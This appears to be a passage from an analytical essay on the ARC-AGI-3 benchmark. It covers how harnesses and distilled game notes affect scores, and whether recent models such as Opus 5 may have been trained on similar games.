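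As described in *ARC-AGI-3*, the Duke harness helped enormously with one unfamiliar game, TR87, and not at all with another, BP35. Neither is among the three games that the paper names as the targets, so the contrast isn't the clear evidence the paper takes it to be that a harness built for known games doesn't carry over to unknown ones. It shows instead that Opus 4.6 could make sense of the screens and had most of the abilities that TR87 requires, but couldn't use them without help in managing its history, and that it was missing something else in BP35.

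Knowledge about the games can also help a model. The software company Agno had GPT-5.6 write notes on what it learned from the public games, then gave them to a smaller model, Gemini Flash. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports that the smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42, while the text it wrote for each game fell from 195,000 tokens to 65,000. Agno was testing its own product, but the result is easy to believe because GPT-5.6 had already done most of the learning. Gemini Flash itself didn't become a faster learner. ARC Prize made the same point with a more extreme example, releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

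In Chollet's formula, Agno's notes would count as prior knowledge and lower the smaller model's intelligence score. The ARC-AGI-3 score is based only on actions, so the notes would raise it. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping the test games secret and leaving specially built systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what a company put into a model's weights.

### Did the models practise on similar games?

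ARC Prize has reason to worry that models have been trained on material like its tests. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on earlier ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning used ARC's number for each colour, although the prompt contained neither the numbering nor the name of the test. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A company could also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then check the answers and train on the correct solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether on purpose or not. The same method would work with games, since a program can check whether a player has completed a level.

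The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the most detailed public argument on this question, which concerns Claude Opus 5. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and has not explained the model's gain over Opus 4.8 on that benchmark. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, where it scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3.

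In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. It can't have learned them by playing, so it must have recognised the type of game or made a good guess from the opening screen. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though he accepts that his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

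Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that two games are weak evidence. The first was conventional and may not have tested novelty, and the second could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Most likely, Opus 5 became a somewhat better learner in general and a much better player of games like those in ARC-AGI-3. There is little evidence, however, of how much it improved in each respect.

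Even less is public about Astra and the models that followed it. The tests with different harnesses and levels of effort compare each model with itself, so its training can't explain the difference in results. They show that memory had a large effect and that longer reasoning helped when memory was poor. They don't show how a model acquired the abilities that better memory allowed it to use. Broad pre-training might have supplied the concepts, or RL on thousands of generated games might have taught the model to explore, test its guesses and keep good notes. Either would produce a model that needs few actions in a new game.

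The two explanations predict different results in games of an unfamiliar kind, where practice on similar ones would help less. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are closed and fully predictable, with fixed goals, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, give only one practice on games, and compare how many actions each needs in new games of several kinds. Experimenters made a similar comparison with rats and flavours in two rooms, but a company would have to pay to train the second copy.
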